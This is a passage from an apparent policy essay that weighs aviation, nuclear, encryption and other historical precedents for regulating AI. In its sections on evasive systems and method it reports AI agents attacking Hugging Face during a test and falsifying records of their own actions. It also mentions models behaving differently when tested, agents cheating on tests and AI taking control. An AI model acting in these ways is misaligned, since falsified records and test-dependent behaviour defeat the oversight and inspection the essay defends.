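Copying is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments controlled physical things much more easily than knowledge or software. For about two decades, for example, the US government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted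 their export. People who badly wanted them got them anyway, and American software companies seem to have lost business to foreign ones. Some technical standards included a deliberately weak version for export, which left security holes that people were still finding in 2023.

Kapoor and Narayanan used the same history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI models are well known, and open-weight models trail the best ones by only months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license new models, then restrict open-weight ones, and might end up controlling what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of licensing to say in advance where the controls would stop.

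Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Hatz describes several proposals to control them and the limits of those proposals. Inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden chips than hidden uranium because chips are not radioactive, and controlling chips does nothing about a model whose weights someone has already released.

AI models are easy to copy, which weakens certification and grounding as precedents. These work in aviation because airlines can't fly an aircraft that the FAA has not approved. Easy copying hardly affects the precedents for investigating accidents or inspecting companies. A developer that trains the largest models still has staff, offices and data centers that an inspector can visit.

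### Fast change and competition

In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Its members were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons. By the 1890s the law also covered motor cars of about a ton, and Parliament did not lift the main restrictions until 1896. Some commentators blame the law for Britain losing its early lead in car making.

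AI rules could become outdated much faster than aircraft rules, since developers release new models every few months, whereas the 737 MAX was a version of an aircraft from 1967. For this reason, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would then watch closely how developers applied the principles, and add specific rules as knowledge improved. Specific rules are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. To enforce a principle, an official has to judge whether a company has met it, and Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators currently have little expertise.

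AI's rapid change is a good reason not to copy rules as detailed as the FAA's design standards for airliners. It is a weaker reason not to copy the FAA's approach to aircraft software, which mainly governs how developers work. Aviation's methods for finding hazards also seem to transfer fairly well. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which analysis tools from aviation and medical devices found hazards in machine-learning systems, although people had to keep monitoring the systems after release.

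Competition makes it hard for AI companies to copy INPO, whose members had local monopolies, but it is a weaker objection to compulsory regulation. Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely, but neither can get ahead by skipping certification, because neither can sell an airliner without it. An AI law would protect companies less from competitors that skip the rules, because a foreign rival could publish its model without permission.

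### Attackers and evasive systems

People may also attack aircraft and reactors deliberately, but governments deal with this mostly through security, which is largely separate from approving designs. After the hijackings of September 2001, Congress gave airport screening to a new agency instead of the FAA. Reactors have fences and armed guards. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator with inadequate security is liable for harm that outsiders cause, and they want AI developers to be responsible for misuse in a similar way. But AI companies sell access to outsiders, whom a reactor operator can keep out.

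The benefit of redundancy is also harder to calculate for attacks than for random faults. If two independent safeguards each fail at random once in a thousand times, both will fail together only once in a million. But an attacker who has learned to defeat both will get through every time and can tell others how. Extra safeguards still help, because each one takes effort to defeat, but nobody can multiply their failure rates to prove that the system is safe. A target like one catastrophe in a billion hours therefore makes little sense for deliberate misuse, and the security rules for aviation and nuclear power are a better precedent for it than their safety rules.

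Aviation has even less of a parallel for a model that can act against its examiners. Boeing employees withheld information from the FAA, but the aircraft could not detect an inspection and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel, because their software recognized emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. A frontier model might behave better under test even if nobody designed it to, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions. Aviation's test results and flight recorders are therefore weaker precedents than they look. Independent inspection is still a good precedent, as long as the inspectors also observe models in ordinary use and keep records the models can't alter.

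Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Examiners can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect its deception, and test it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. These are real advantages, but Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which weakens that assumption.

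### Disagreement about the danger, and the first disaster

Aviation experts agree that crashes happen and roughly how often, though they may disagree about how to prevent them. AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is even possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these experts will ever reach a consensus. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that people on both sides could accept, such as transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Disagreement about the risk makes it hard to justify refusing a model a licence because of an estimated probability of catastrophe, but it does not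 make aviation's reporting systems a less useful precedent.

Nuclear history suggests that governments need not wait for full agreement before regulating. Scientists still dispute the effect of small doses of radiation, yet the NRC has limited those doses for decades. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the simple story that the bombing of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Most later crises over the spread of weapons centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

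The most serious difference is that the first AI disaster might be unrecoverable. After every air crash and reactor accident so far, governments could still investigate and change the rules. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists AI failures that might be irreversible, including runaway automation and the use of models to make biological weapons. If one of these came first, trial and error would fail, and so would any plan that relied on a smaller disaster as a warning.

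Most AI failures so far have been small, and people can learn from them, but the lessons will prevent a catastrophe only if the small failures resemble it. The United crew's near miss before the crash of TWA flight 514 showed exactly what needed fixing. It is much less clear what an agent that cheats on a test reveals about one that might try to take control. Nuclear engineers could also calculate risks in advance, as they did for small leaks in 1974, but AI developers do not yet understand their models well enough to do the same.

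### What scholars make of such comparisons

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can supply concepts, warnings and bolder policy options even if the technologies are not very similar. The 43 works in the review include good examples. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, no country tries to dominate the world with AI, because its rivals could sabotage the computers it would need. Toby Ord drew a warning from the Manhattan Project, which lost secrets to Soviet spies despite its heavy security. He concluded that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and they would have little time left to do it.

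The review may make the comparison look more useful than it is, however. Hatz selected works that drew on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI, which would leave out a scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it. The works on domestic safety regulation treat agencies such as the NRC and the FAA as possible models, and Hatz describes them as a fairly new and "quite optimistic" group. The defence helps these works least, because using an agency as a model does require close similarity.

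Vermeer proposes different precedents depending on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous AI requires scarce resources and equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls may suit it. If AI poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. If it is both dangerous and easy to build, genetic engineering may be the best guide. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. This succeeded partly because a small group of researchers agreed about the risks. A call in 2023 to pause AI development failed, and even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer's approach is more useful than searching for one correct analogy, but policymakers would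 still have to agree on which description fits AI, and they currently disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A country that builds unsafe reactors mostly harms itself, so governments never raced to build them. Kierans and colleagues also prefer the comparison with power stations, but they liken a meltdown to an AI system taking control, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative.

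The journalist Derek Thompson is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument, including their point that new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies and displace workers. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because models acquire abilities that surprise even their developers. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that automated tools have outperformed people at finding security flaws for years, and that defenders made good use of them without government restrictions on the tools. This reply works better for cybersecurity than for biology, since making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program.

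An analogy can also influence a debate before anyone has checked it. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) describes several from the early debate about nanotechnology. Scientists compared tiny carbon tubes to asbestos fibres and won funding for research into health risks, but the comparison also drew attention away from ethical and social questions. European officials cited the public backlash against genetically modified food as a failure to avoid, while members of the public cited it as proof that ordinary people could resist a technology they didn't want. People in the debate about AI similarly cite Three Mile Island for two different purposes.

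Schwarz-Plaschg adds that an analogy persuades people partly because they trust the speaker and already know the story. That may be why aircraft and reactors come up so often in arguments about AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, analogies also help determine which risks reach the regulatory agenda. Comparing AI to an airliner, for instance, directs attention to sudden accidents and away from lost jobs. Schwarz-Plaschg advises using several analogies and noticing where each one fails.

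### Common faults of method

People who want to learn how to make a technology safe tend to study industries that became safe. Suppose governments licensed ten dangerous industries and three became safe. Someone who looked only at those three would conclude that licensing always works. Even someone who studied all ten would need to compare them with unlicensed industries to know whether licensing works.

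American steamboats are a less encouraging precedent than aircraft. In 1838 the four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress then required inspections, but it did not define a safe boiler, and it let local judges choose the inspectors. After another disaster in 1852, Congress passed a stricter law in less than five weeks. That law was still in force in 1865, when the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 or more people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. Accidents did lead to new laws, as people waiting for an AI warning shot would expect, but a service that could enforce the rules consistently came 33 years after the first law.

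Two laws of 1906 had other weaknesses. Large meatpackers came to support federal inspection after winning concessions, including taxpayer funding, and compliance costs fell more heavily on their smaller rivals. Medicine makers had to list ingredients truthfully, but the Supreme Court held that the law did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Mandatory disclosure can leave a similar gap in AI if a company must publish its test results but need not show that its model is safe.

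Studying a single case cannot separate the effects of changes that happened together, such as the creation of INPO and the NRC's reforms. Hatz notes that scholars of nuclear history acknowledge this problem and that the surviving records may also be biased.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Davis-Besse memo stands out now, but anyone judging fairly the people who missed it would consider how many other warnings looked just as serious and were not followed by an accident.

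Advocates may also choose a policy first and then look for a precedent. Sam Altman cited the IAEA in 2023 when proposing an international body for AI. Amodei compared AI to aircraft when he wanted models tested before release, and cited banking when he wanted evaluators inside the companies. Each comparison may be sound, but a precedent adds little support to a policy the advocate would have kept regardless of the history. One test is to ask what discovery about the precedent would change the advocate's mind.

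### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May gave officials a way to guard against bad analogies. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they presume. Then, before discussing what to do, they list how each precedent that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. The book gives an example from 1976, when a new strain of flu at an American army base reminded officials of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the expected epidemic never came.

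Comparing the three fields is a good way to test David Robinson's claim that AI companies don't know how to prevent disasters "but other people do." The claim assumes that safeguards developed for pumps and pilots would also restrain software that can look for a way around them. AI companies are known to have made ordinary mistakes, such as running a test in which the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have, but it is unclear how often models behave differently when they are being tested.

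| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Small mistakes by staff can combine into a serious failure | Nobody understands a frontier model as well as engineers understand a reactor |
| Warnings often precede an accident, and someone has to act on them | A model can sometimes falsify the records that investigators need |
| Commercial pressure tempts managers to cut safety work | An attacker can be a paying customer |

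Aviation, nuclear power and AI are alike in how people run a dangerous operation, and AI differs from the other two mostly because of the model itself. People from airlines and nuclear plants could therefore probably teach AI companies to isolate their tests, follow up on warnings and stop work when something looks wrong. But nobody in either industry has ever had to judge whether a machine's aims are safe, so they could not teach AI companies how to do that for a model.
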